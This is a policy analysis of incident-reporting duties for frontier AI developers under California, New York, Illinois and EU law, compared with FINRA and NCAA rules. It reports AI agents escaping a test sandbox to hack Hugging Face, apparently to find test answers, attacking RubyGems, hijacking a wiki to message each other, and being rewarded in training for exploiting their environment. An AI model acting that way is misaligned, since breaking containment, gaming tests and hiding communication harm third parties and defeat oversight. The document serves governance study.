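# Duties to report incidents inside frontier AI companies, and who is liable when nobody reports

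## What a duty to report is and who owes it

A duty to report is a rule that makes it an offence to know about an incident or breach and not report it, even for someone who caused no harm. Such rules are common in industries where accidents kill people. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) surveys nine safety-critical industries and notes that American hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, and airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration.

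Governments have begun to impose such duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require them to report certain serious events, and laws in New York and Illinois will do so from the start of 2027. Incidents in 2026 showed how much is still left to the companies' discretion. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out actions on computers by themselves) running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. Fischer and Presta (2026) recount both cases in *AI Goes Off Script* and point out that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report a breakout, and that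 no breakout so far has clearly met the state laws' threshold for reporting.

An employee can have a duty to report an incident internally, and the company can have a duty to report it externally, to a regulator or another authority. The frontier AI laws place their reporting duty on the company, not on the employee who saw the incident.

### The reporting chain

A report starts when a person or an automated monitor detects a possible incident. An employee tells a superior, the company decides what to do and tells an authority, the authority investigates, and somebody may face a penalty. The process can stop at any of these steps.

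A duty to report can fail at several stages. In an invented example, a developer called Halden AI tests a new agent over a weekend, and the agent uses a stolen password to enter a haulage firm's payroll server. A monitor raises an alert, but it is one of nine hundred and may go unopened. If an engineer opens it on Monday, she may blame a badly configured test, fix the configuration and tell no one. If she tells her manager, he may put off raising it until after the product launch. If he does raise it, the legal team may decide that the law does not apply because nobody was hurt. If Halden does report, it may send only four vague lines to a public inbox. If a regulator reads the email and asks for the logs, Halden may have already deleted them on its usual schedule. Even if the regulator gets the logs and fines Halden, the company may pay the fine while the manager who delayed the report gets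 a bonus for launching on time.

OpenAI's detection failed in the Hugging Face attack. According to the broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI took longer to discover a breach in Australia. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model got into non-public statistics of Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June, and that the company learnt of this in August, while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack.

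More monitoring software would help, but only to a limited extent. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. That figure comes from commercial services rather than test environments, so it applies only roughly here, but it suggests that a reporting rule has to cover people as well as monitoring software.

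A rule that punishes a company only for failing to report incidents it knows about also gives it some reason to avoid finding out about them. OpenAI has proposed a partial fix. In a post covered in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked California to require monitoring of frontier models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents.

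The best-documented case of a company deciding not to pass on an internal report concerns a user's behavior rather than a model's. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia who had described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees examined the messages and some thought the Canadian police should know, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. The company's leaders decided not to tell the police and banned the account. In February 2026 the teenager killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, first her mother and stepbrother at the family home and then six people at a nearby school, according to the police account in The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

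OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), told the Canadian government in a letter that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral, but would refer the same account today under its revised protocol. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that families have since claimed in court that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. Whatever the courts decide, a law requiring employees to report internally would have changed nothing here, because the monitor had flagged the account and employees had already raised it internally.

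The Medicare breach got past that stage, but the external report was delayed. OpenAI did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address. The company later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. "It is better to inform, even with partial information," its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October. How the recipient handles a report also matters. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

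In Europe, a regulator can know about an incident without having received a formal report. A European Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv that the EU's AI Office was in contact with OpenAI about the "RubyGems" incident but that the company had filed no formal incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). It is unclear whether the incident was serious enough to require one under the AI Act. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

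### Three rules that people confuse

A *duty to report* penalises people who fail to report an incident, and a *duty to cooperate* penalises people who refuse to hand over records or answer questions in an investigation. A *right to report* protects people who report, usually through whistleblower protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines whistleblower protection as legal safeguards against retaliation for people, generally employees, who report wrongdoing in an organisation. Retaliation means dismissing, demoting, suing or otherwise harming someone because they reported.

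A right to report is easy to mistake for a duty in company documents. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides that "any employee can raise concerns" about violations. This wording permits reporting but doesn't require it, so an employee who sees a violation and says nothing has still complied. According to the paper, the framework guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation, so even the right is weak.

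Whistleblower rights written into law also have gaps. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees it protects, as Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Bommasani and colleagues raise the broader problem that many whistleblower laws focus on reports of illegal acts. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may be doing something dangerous but legal.

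A duty to cooperate is stronger than a duty to report in one respect, since it compels answers, but it needs an investigator who already suspects something, whereas a duty to report applies before anyone asks. Companies may also fail to answer an investigator's questions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) in September 2026 and sued the company in November. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), his office maintains that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. The complaint describes the company's replies as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted letters. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office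 and will continue to do so. No court has tested the allegations.

Bonta's office has invited "anyone with information relevant to this case" to come forward, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state is turning to voluntary reports because, by its account, it has not received the answers it sought to compel. For an employee considering whether to respond, the strength of the protection for people who report matters a great deal. A duty to report should come with a protected right to do so, because otherwise an employee risks being penalized for staying silent and fired for reporting.

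### Incident, error and misconduct

The response to a report should depend on what went wrong. A model may do something that nobody intended or ordered. A person may make an honest mistake, such as leaving a test environment open to the internet. Or a person may knowingly do wrong, such as by deleting logs, misleading a regulator or telling a junior colleague to keep quiet.

When a model causes an incident, the urgent work is to contain it, warn the victims and tell other developers. An honest mistake calls for a better procedure, and punishing it mostly teaches people to hide the next one. Wei and Heim find a consensus among researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Most of the learning also comes from near misses. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm. Penalties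 should be reserved for misconduct, and a duty to report exists to catch one form of it, concealment.

Real incidents are seldom easy to classify. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents in tests overseen by Irregular, an Israeli security company. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said the isolation guards had not been set up as intended and the models had not subverted any safeguards. OpenAI and California describe the Hugging Face attack differently, and each has an interest in its own version. OpenAI describes agents taking "dangerous actions that no human directed", while California says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

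The duty to report should therefore attach to the event, not its cause. On the first day nobody knows the cause, and an engineer who must first decide whether she is looking at an error or an offence will probably wait. That can be decided later, and the answer may change. Halden's badly configured test is an honest error on Saturday, but the incident becomes misconduct if the engineer deletes the logs on Monday.

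A duty to report also covers conduct that ordinary hacking law may miss. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that the attacker accessed a computer intentionally, and Fischer and Presta argue that when an AI system acts by itself, no one is clearly responsible. The break-in may therefore be nobody's crime, but a duty to report would still apply to a person who chose to keep quiet about it afterwards.

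### Who knows, and who loses by speaking

The central difficulty is that the party with the information is also the one it can hurt. Frontier developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Anthropic was using an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April. Outsiders see little of what happens in such a period. Bommasani and colleagues note that most of what outsiders learn about developers' practices comes from what the developers choose to disclose.

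Employees are often the first people to see that something has gone wrong, but they may not report it because the mistake was their own or because their manager would not want to hear about it. Wei and Heim report that both individuals and companies commonly name legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their top reasons for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if courts could not obtain the reports as evidence. The same fear can lead companies to keep fewer records, so even an honest report may contain little.

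A company also has reason not to disclose an incident. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and commissioned an independent one, and California then sued OpenAI over the attack. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiries, so the case does not clearly show a company being punished for candour. But lawyers may still advise other developers to disclose less because the lawsuit followed the reports.

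### Why a fine on the company may miss the person

The law usually deals with wrongdoing at work through vicarious liability, which makes a firm liable for wrongs its employees commit in their work, however careful the firm was. If a delivery driver, while making deliveries, carelessly injures a pedestrian, the pedestrian can claim from the delivery company even if the company proves it trained him well. The rule makes sense for compensation because the company has the money, earns the profit from the deliveries and can supervise the driver.

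Liability is harder to assign when nobody reports. If Halden AI is fined, the company pays, and the manager who buried the report may be unaffected or may already have moved to a competitor. The fine affects him only if Halden finds out who knew and disciplines him, and a company that benefited from the silence has little incentive to investigate. Penalising only employees fails too, because the penalty can fall on people who had no power to decide whether to report. Tumbler Ridge suggests this problem, since the reviewers had no authority over the referral and more senior people did.

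Self-regulatory bodies are useful models here. These are private organisations that make rules for their members, investigate them and penalise them, with or without state oversight. FINRA does this for US brokerage firms and the NCAA for American college sport. Both apply one rulebook to organisations and the individuals in them, so a brokerage and its broker, or a university and its coach, can each be penalised for their part in the same concealment. Frontier AI has no equivalent. The nearest thing is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, but its commitments to internal controls and audits are made by the companies, not by the individuals who work there. The comparison is also limited because a broker whom FINRA bars can no longer work for its member firms, whereas an AI engineer needs no licence to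 work at another laboratory.

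## What the company must report to government, and when

Frontier developers' reporting duties come from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's AI Act. A Code of Practice gives the details of the EU duties. The definitions in these laws are narrow, so OpenAI may have had no duty to tell any US state about the Hugging Face attack.

### California, New York and Illinois

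SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). It binds every "frontier developer", meaning a person (in practice, a company) who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

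Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident". The text of the act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
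- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

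A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The four vague lines that Halden AI sent in the earlier example might be enough. The developer may amend its report when it learns more, but the act does not require a fuller one.

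Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" class. Smaller frontier developers must report the same incidents by the same deadlines, but the penalty section does not cover them. A young laboratory that has spent heavily on computing and sold little could therefore fail to report an incident without owing a civil penalty under the act.

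SB 53 does not require individual employees or executives to report an incident, or to pay if the company fails to report one. Its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk also applies only to the developer. Companies must notify their safety staff of their "rights and responsibilities", but the section requiring this notice gives those staff only rights, mainly protection from retaliation. Halden's engineer would not violate SB 53 by deleting the logs, because the law has no general requirement to keep records of an incident.

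New York and Illinois use California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). New York's RAISE allows much less time to report than California's law. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, gives RAISE's deadline as 72 hours and describes the law as otherwise quite similar to California's. Both RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 place the reporting duty on the developer. The recipient of the report and the penalty may still differ between states, so a company covered by all three laws has to check both in each statute.

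### The European Union

The EU sets its threshold at a tenth of California's. Its safety duties bind any company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, grants a waiver. The office has had enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires these companies, which the Act calls providers, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with the steps they have taken in response. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these outcomes:

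- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper adds that the Act defines many of these terms vaguely or not at all.

The Code of Practice sets deadlines, in days, for reports that must be made without "undue delay". These deadlines bind only the companies that have signed the Code, although news reports sometimes attribute them to Article 55 itself, as Fortune (2026) did. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta has not, and must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. Kodama and Chen give the deadlines as follows.

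| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
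| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code also requires much more information than SB 53. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reports must include a root cause analysis, the chain of events and the corrective measures. The company must keep its documentation for at least five years. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice.

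The fines are larger too. Article 101 caps them at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* gives a range for the whole Act that reaches €35 million or 7% of global turnover, but that top rate is for other violations. The provider pays the fine, and Article 55 puts no duty on the employee who saw the incident or the executive who decided not to report it.

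### The Hugging Face breach under SB 53

The Hugging Face attack began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off some safety filters and confined the models to a test environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The agents that broke out ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, and were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July.

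Three of SB 53's four categories are easy to rule out. The weights category requires death or injury, and there is no sign of either. The loss-of-control category has the same requirement, so it doesn't apply however completely OpenAI lost control. The catastrophic-risk category comes closer, because the act's list of conduct includes both an autonomous cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. But nobody has claimed harm near the act's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the act does not count a fall in a company's share value as damage.

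That leaves deception, and every element of it has to be present.

This reporting duty applies only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have done so, since they bypassed restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information. But a model can bypass restrictions without deceiving its developer, and when the two lawyers wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

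The deception must also have served to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The agents did get around the controls, but that satisfies this element only if they did so by deception, so this element depends on the previous one.

The conduct must have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This incident happened during an evaluation designed to elicit cyberattacks on targets inside the test. Arnold and Llerena consider the requirement arguably met because nothing suggests that OpenAI had planned for an attack on a real company.

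Finally, the conduct must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena find this the hardest element to satisfy, because the breach did limited financial damage, injured nobody and was far from causing mass casualties. They point out that most improvements in a model's capabilities make its actions potentially more consequential. California could cite OpenAI's own statement about the incident, which called it a "warning shot" for the company and the world, and evidence that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls without proper safeguards. That statement will make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the incident revealed no added risk.

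Even so, SB 53 probably did not require a report, because it is doubtful on the public facts that the deception element was met. Doubt about any one element is enough for a company's lawyers to advise against filing. Outsiders could not easily find out whether OpenAI filed anyway, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the reports every year.

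As the victim, Hugging Face had clearer duties. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that ordinary data breach notification duties apply to a hacked company whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. If a developer's model attacks another company, SB 53 does not require the developer to warn that company.

### The same breach under EU law

The breach fits the EU's list of harms only loosely. Nobody died, and there was no irreversible disruption because Hugging Face contained the intrusion, even if a site that hosts AI models counts as critical infrastructure. Harm to property is arguable, since the agents reached internal datasets and credentials. The fundamental-rights category might apply if they also reached personal data. When Hugging Face made its announcement, it was still checking whether the attack had affected partner or customer data.

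The Code's "serious cybersecurity breach" fits better, because the agents moved through OpenAI's research systems before they reached Hugging Face's. But this category appears only in the Code's timetable, not in the Act's list of harms. OpenAI would struggle to ignore it because it signed the Code. A company that has not signed could argue that a breach causing none of the listed harms is not a serious incident.

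Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers such tests. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European policy institute cep, argues that it does not, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on it. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the exclusion does not extend to tests under real-world conditions. It also reports a Commission official's view, first published by Euronews, that the Act can apply when a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

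The exemption is weaker here than cep suggests. cep treats the affected model as unreleased, but Arnold and Llerena describe two models and call only one unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI was the provider of a model on the market, and that model took part in the attack. A laboratory that tested only unreleased models would have a better defence.

OpenAI told the Commission about the attack before going public, as Anthropic did about its own incidents, according to officials quoted by The Indian Express. If OpenAI first knew of the attack on 16 July, the Code's five-day deadline fell on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced it publicly, so the company seems to have reported on time. New York's 72-hour deadline, had it applied, would have fallen on 19 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 31 July. OpenAI says it learnt of the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed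 it. If it knew before 16 July, all three deadlines would have fallen earlier.

The AI Office's investigation also covers Anthropic, and both companies have received requests for information, according to Euronews reporting cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has said that such requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. By mid-October the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty.

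### RubyGems and the German wiki

Independent researchers reported on 11 September that agents OpenAI was testing had attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, on 11 May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, by Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey, reports that the agents also tried to steal users' credentials, though it is unclear whether they succeeded. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to get onto the internet, but said they did so for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information. Euractiv adds that the company could not confirm the claim that its agents had looked for security flaws to exploit.

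Whether OpenAI was right not to file a formal report with the AI Office depends on whose account of the incident is true. If the agents did nothing harmful, there was nothing to report. If they tried to steal credentials and failed, that was a near miss, which the EU's definition does not cover. If they succeeded, the Code's five-day category may apply. Under SB 53, only the deception category could apply, since nobody was hurt. The company whose agents are under suspicion is the first to decide which of these rules applies, and in this case the public learnt of the incident from outside researchers.

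OpenAI agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki for about two months in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about this, according to Fortune and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it, but the Commission's confirmation is the better evidence. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI filed before or after the researchers exposed the wiki.

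The wiki, a disused website full of agents' messages, fits the categories even less well than RubyGems does. OpenAI has said that the AI community lacks a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developer did not intend. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the EU Code is such a standard and OpenAI had signed it, but the wiki fits none of its categories cleanly.

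### What the drafter has to decide

The most important choice is whether the duty to report depends on harm or on an observable event. Most of SB 53's categories depend on harm, and the government would already know about an incident that had killed more than 50 people. The deception category does not require harm, but it requires conclusions about a model's methods and about future risk that nobody can reach in the first few days. Arnold and Llerena object that reports exist to produce this information, so the law should not require a company to have it before reporting.

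A rule could instead apply whenever a model reaches a computer system or network that its developer did not authorise it to reach. An engineer can usually check this in the logs on the first day. The Hugging Face attack would qualify. The RubyGems incident probably would too, even if OpenAI's account is correct, provided the test was meant to keep the agents off the internet. This rule would produce many reports about trivial events, so the first report should be short.

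Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires companies to report near misses, although Wei and Heim count them as incidents. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), Gomez and colleagues found this gap when they compared the two laws. They also found no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, and no way to escalate an incident because its harm would be irreversible.

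The RubyGems and wiki incidents came in the months before the Hugging Face attack, and either might have looked too small to report alone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one OpenAI training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their normal tools failed, and that in some cases the training process rewarded them for it. A regulator that had received all of this by June might still have done nothing, but it could at least have asked about the pattern.

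Incidents are harder to count when they involve groups of agents. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, a separate reporting rule for high-risk AI systems, because the guidance assumes that one system causes one event. The paper argues that the guidance should cover harm from interactions between systems and harm that builds up over many occurrences. A rule for frontier developers needs the same wording to cover cases where hundreds of agents each do something minor.

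California's SB 53 covers internal models better than EU law does. Its duties start when a developer begins training, and the reporting form covers internal use. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The EU has more useful incident categories, but its exemption for testing may exclude the models most likely to cause trouble. A drafter could combine California's coverage with the EU's categories.

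US securities rules let the company judge whether an incident is serious enough to report. CNA explains that a listed company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once it determines that the incident is material to investors. SB 53's "materially increased catastrophic risk" test works in much the same way, since the developer decides first and the attorney general can challenge the decision only after hearing of the incident. An objective test will sometimes require reports of the wrong events, but it gives the engineer and the company's lawyer less to argue about. The legislature could also have widened SB 53's existing reporting categories with few extra words. The chapter on protecting staff counts the theft of model weights that damages only property, while the reporting chapter requires injury.

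### LawAI's amendments and the federal bills

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows. They would also require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in biology or cyberattack, and failures of safety or security. An agency with narrow rulemaking powers would refine the list of reportable events as some become familiar. Their test is flexible, but on its own it would leave the developer to judge what to report, so the agency's list would have to be specific.

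After the Hugging Face attack, a regulator needed to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had, how long detection took, whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, and how quickly it warned those affected. SB 53 doesn't require a report to include any of this. Arnold and Llerena would also let an agency specify what a report must contain and give it investigative powers to get the rest.

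One proposal would limit the reporting burden by asking companies for a simple notice while they are still dealing with an incident and a full report afterwards. Companies could put less urgent matters in periodic reports, which they might anonymise and aggregate. The EU Code already follows this two-step pattern with its updates and final report, and the same pattern would have suited the Medicare breach, which OpenAI reported late. Anonymised reports suit near misses, but they prevent a regulator from questioning the company involved.

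Some critics worry that tougher rules will lead companies to disclose less. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, quotes Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia, who fears that companies will hide vulnerabilities if reporting them automatically brings punishment or a shutdown. This is a good argument against penalising companies for the incidents they report, but a weak one against penalising them for failing to report, since they can avoid that penalty by reporting.

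Members of Congress introduced two bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, includes incident reporting, independent audits and continuing assessments. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow or shut them down, and would give federal officials emergency powers to intervene. CNA reported that by mid-September senators were also considering a "duty of care" that would require companies to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. By the end of November, when Fischer and Presta wrote, none of this had produced a clear federal duty to report a breakout.

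If Congress passes a reporting law, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate the federal rule under SB 53, provided it is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated rule then meets SB 53's reporting requirements by doing so. If it breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53, so California's attorney general could still sue a large developer that failed to report.

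## How self-regulatory bodies require members to report and cooperate

Unlike the frontier AI laws, the rulebooks of stockbroking, college sport, professional tennis and the legal profession put reporting duties on individuals. They differ most on how much a person must know before failing to report becomes an offence, and on whether someone under investigation may refuse to answer questions.

### What brokerage firms must report to FINRA

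The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, oversees FINRA. FINRA's Rule 4530 requires members to report, and its Rule 8210 requires them to cooperate.

The first rule, FINRA's *4530. Reporting Requirements*, gives a firm 30 calendar days to report any event on a fixed list. The list includes a written customer complaint alleging theft or forgery, a charge brought by a regulator, a felony indictment and a court judgment or settlement above a set sum. Nearly all of these events leave a document that somebody can date, so there is little to dispute. The firm must also report when it disciplines one of its own people by suspension, dismissal, or a fine or withheld pay of more than $2,500. A brokerage therefore can't sack a broker and keep the reason to itself. SB 53 has no similar requirement, so if Halden AI dismissed an engineer over an incident,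 it would not have to tell California.

FINRA's 30-day reporting period starts when the firm "knows or should have known" of the event. A complaint alleging theft starts the period even if it sits unread in a compliance inbox, provided a competent firm would have read it. By contrast, SB 53's 15-day period starts only when the developer discovers the incident. FINRA's wording removes much of the incentive to avoid finding out. That standard would be harder to apply to Halden's nine hundred alerts, because someone would have to decide which of them a careful laboratory would have opened, and by when.

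Firms also have to report some breaches that no outsider has noticed. A firm has 30 days to report once it has concluded, or "reasonably should have concluded", that it or one of its people broke a securities law or rule. To exclude minor breaches, FINRA expects reports of a firm's own breaches only where the impact is or could be widespread, or where a material failure of the firm's systems involved numerous customers, multiple errors or large sums. This duty is more demanding than reporting a complaint the firm has received, because the firm must make a legal judgement about whether a rule was broken. It can delay that judgement for a long time by claiming to be still investigating, but the word "reasonably" lets FINRA argue that it should have finished sooner.

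The duty on employees is much narrower. Each "associated person", roughly anyone who works in the firm's securities business, must promptly tell the firm about events on the fixed list, and the firm reports them to FINRA. The duty doesn't cover breaches that nobody has yet complained of or charged. So a broker who suspects that a colleague is stealing from clients has no duty under Rule 4530 to say so, though the firm's own policies may well require it.

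Employees miss even this narrow duty. FINRA's *Regulatory Events Reporting* describes firms whose staff did not pass on customer complaints and civil judgments because they did not know they had to. Engineers at an AI company would miss a similar duty for the same reason if it appeared only in a policy they signed in their first week.

### How FINRA compels answers

Rule 8210 lets FINRA's staff demand documents, written answers and testimony, under oath if they ask for it. The rule's text, *8210. Provision of Information and Testimony and Inspection and Copying of Books*, allows no one to refuse. It applies to firms, the people who work for them and, as FINRA (2026) explains in a filing with the SEC, people who used to work for them and are still within FINRA's jurisdiction.

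FINRA needs Rule 8210 because it cannot issue subpoenas. According to its *Regulatory Notice 25-11* (2025), FINRA may seek to expel a firm or bar a person for failing to respond or for giving an untruthful or incomplete response. FINRA reported in an undated article that more than a third of the cases in which it had barred individuals over the previous two years involved violations of the rule.

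Several details of the rule would suit an AI incident:

- An employee who receives a personal request cannot satisfy it by giving the material to the firm, according to FINRA's guidance on the rule. The employer therefore can't filter the answer.
- FINRA can penalise the individuals responsible for answering on the firm's behalf, as well as the firm.
- A firm must produce records that someone else holds if it has the legal right to obtain them on demand, as FINRA's *Information and Testimony Requests* explains. A developer could not withhold logs merely because they sat on an outside testing company's servers.
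- FINRA's staff decide whether a record is relevant and need not explain why, a position that the SEC took in a case described by the U.S. Court of Appeals.
- Foreign secrecy law is no excuse. FINRA makes no exception for firms whose records or staff are in countries that forbid the disclosure.

Since 26 May 2026, FINRA has sent its requests to firms only through an electronic portal that every member already uses, and a request counts as received once FINRA transmits it. By contrast, OpenAI's notice of the Medicare breach went to a publicly available email address. A single time-stamped channel, used in both directions, would settle arguments about who had told whom and when.

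Legal privilege still lets firms withhold communications with their lawyers. A company that runs its whole internal inquiry through outside counsel can therefore keep a lot from an investigator, though privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts or the logs.

### College sport and the North Carolina A&T case

The NCAA requires its member universities to report breaches of its rules and to cooperate with its investigations. Bylaw 19.2 of its Division I manual also requires athletes and current and former staff to cooperate.

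The NCAA's *Division I Enforcement Charging Guidelines* set out when its investigators will bring a charge. The NCAA enforces much of the reporting duty by charging the university with "lack of institutional control". Signs that a university does have control include reporting any breach to the NCAA and telling everyone in its athletics programme that they must report "perceived or potential violations" and can do so without fear of reprisal. The threshold for reporting is lower than FINRA's, since a person need only perceive a possible violation.

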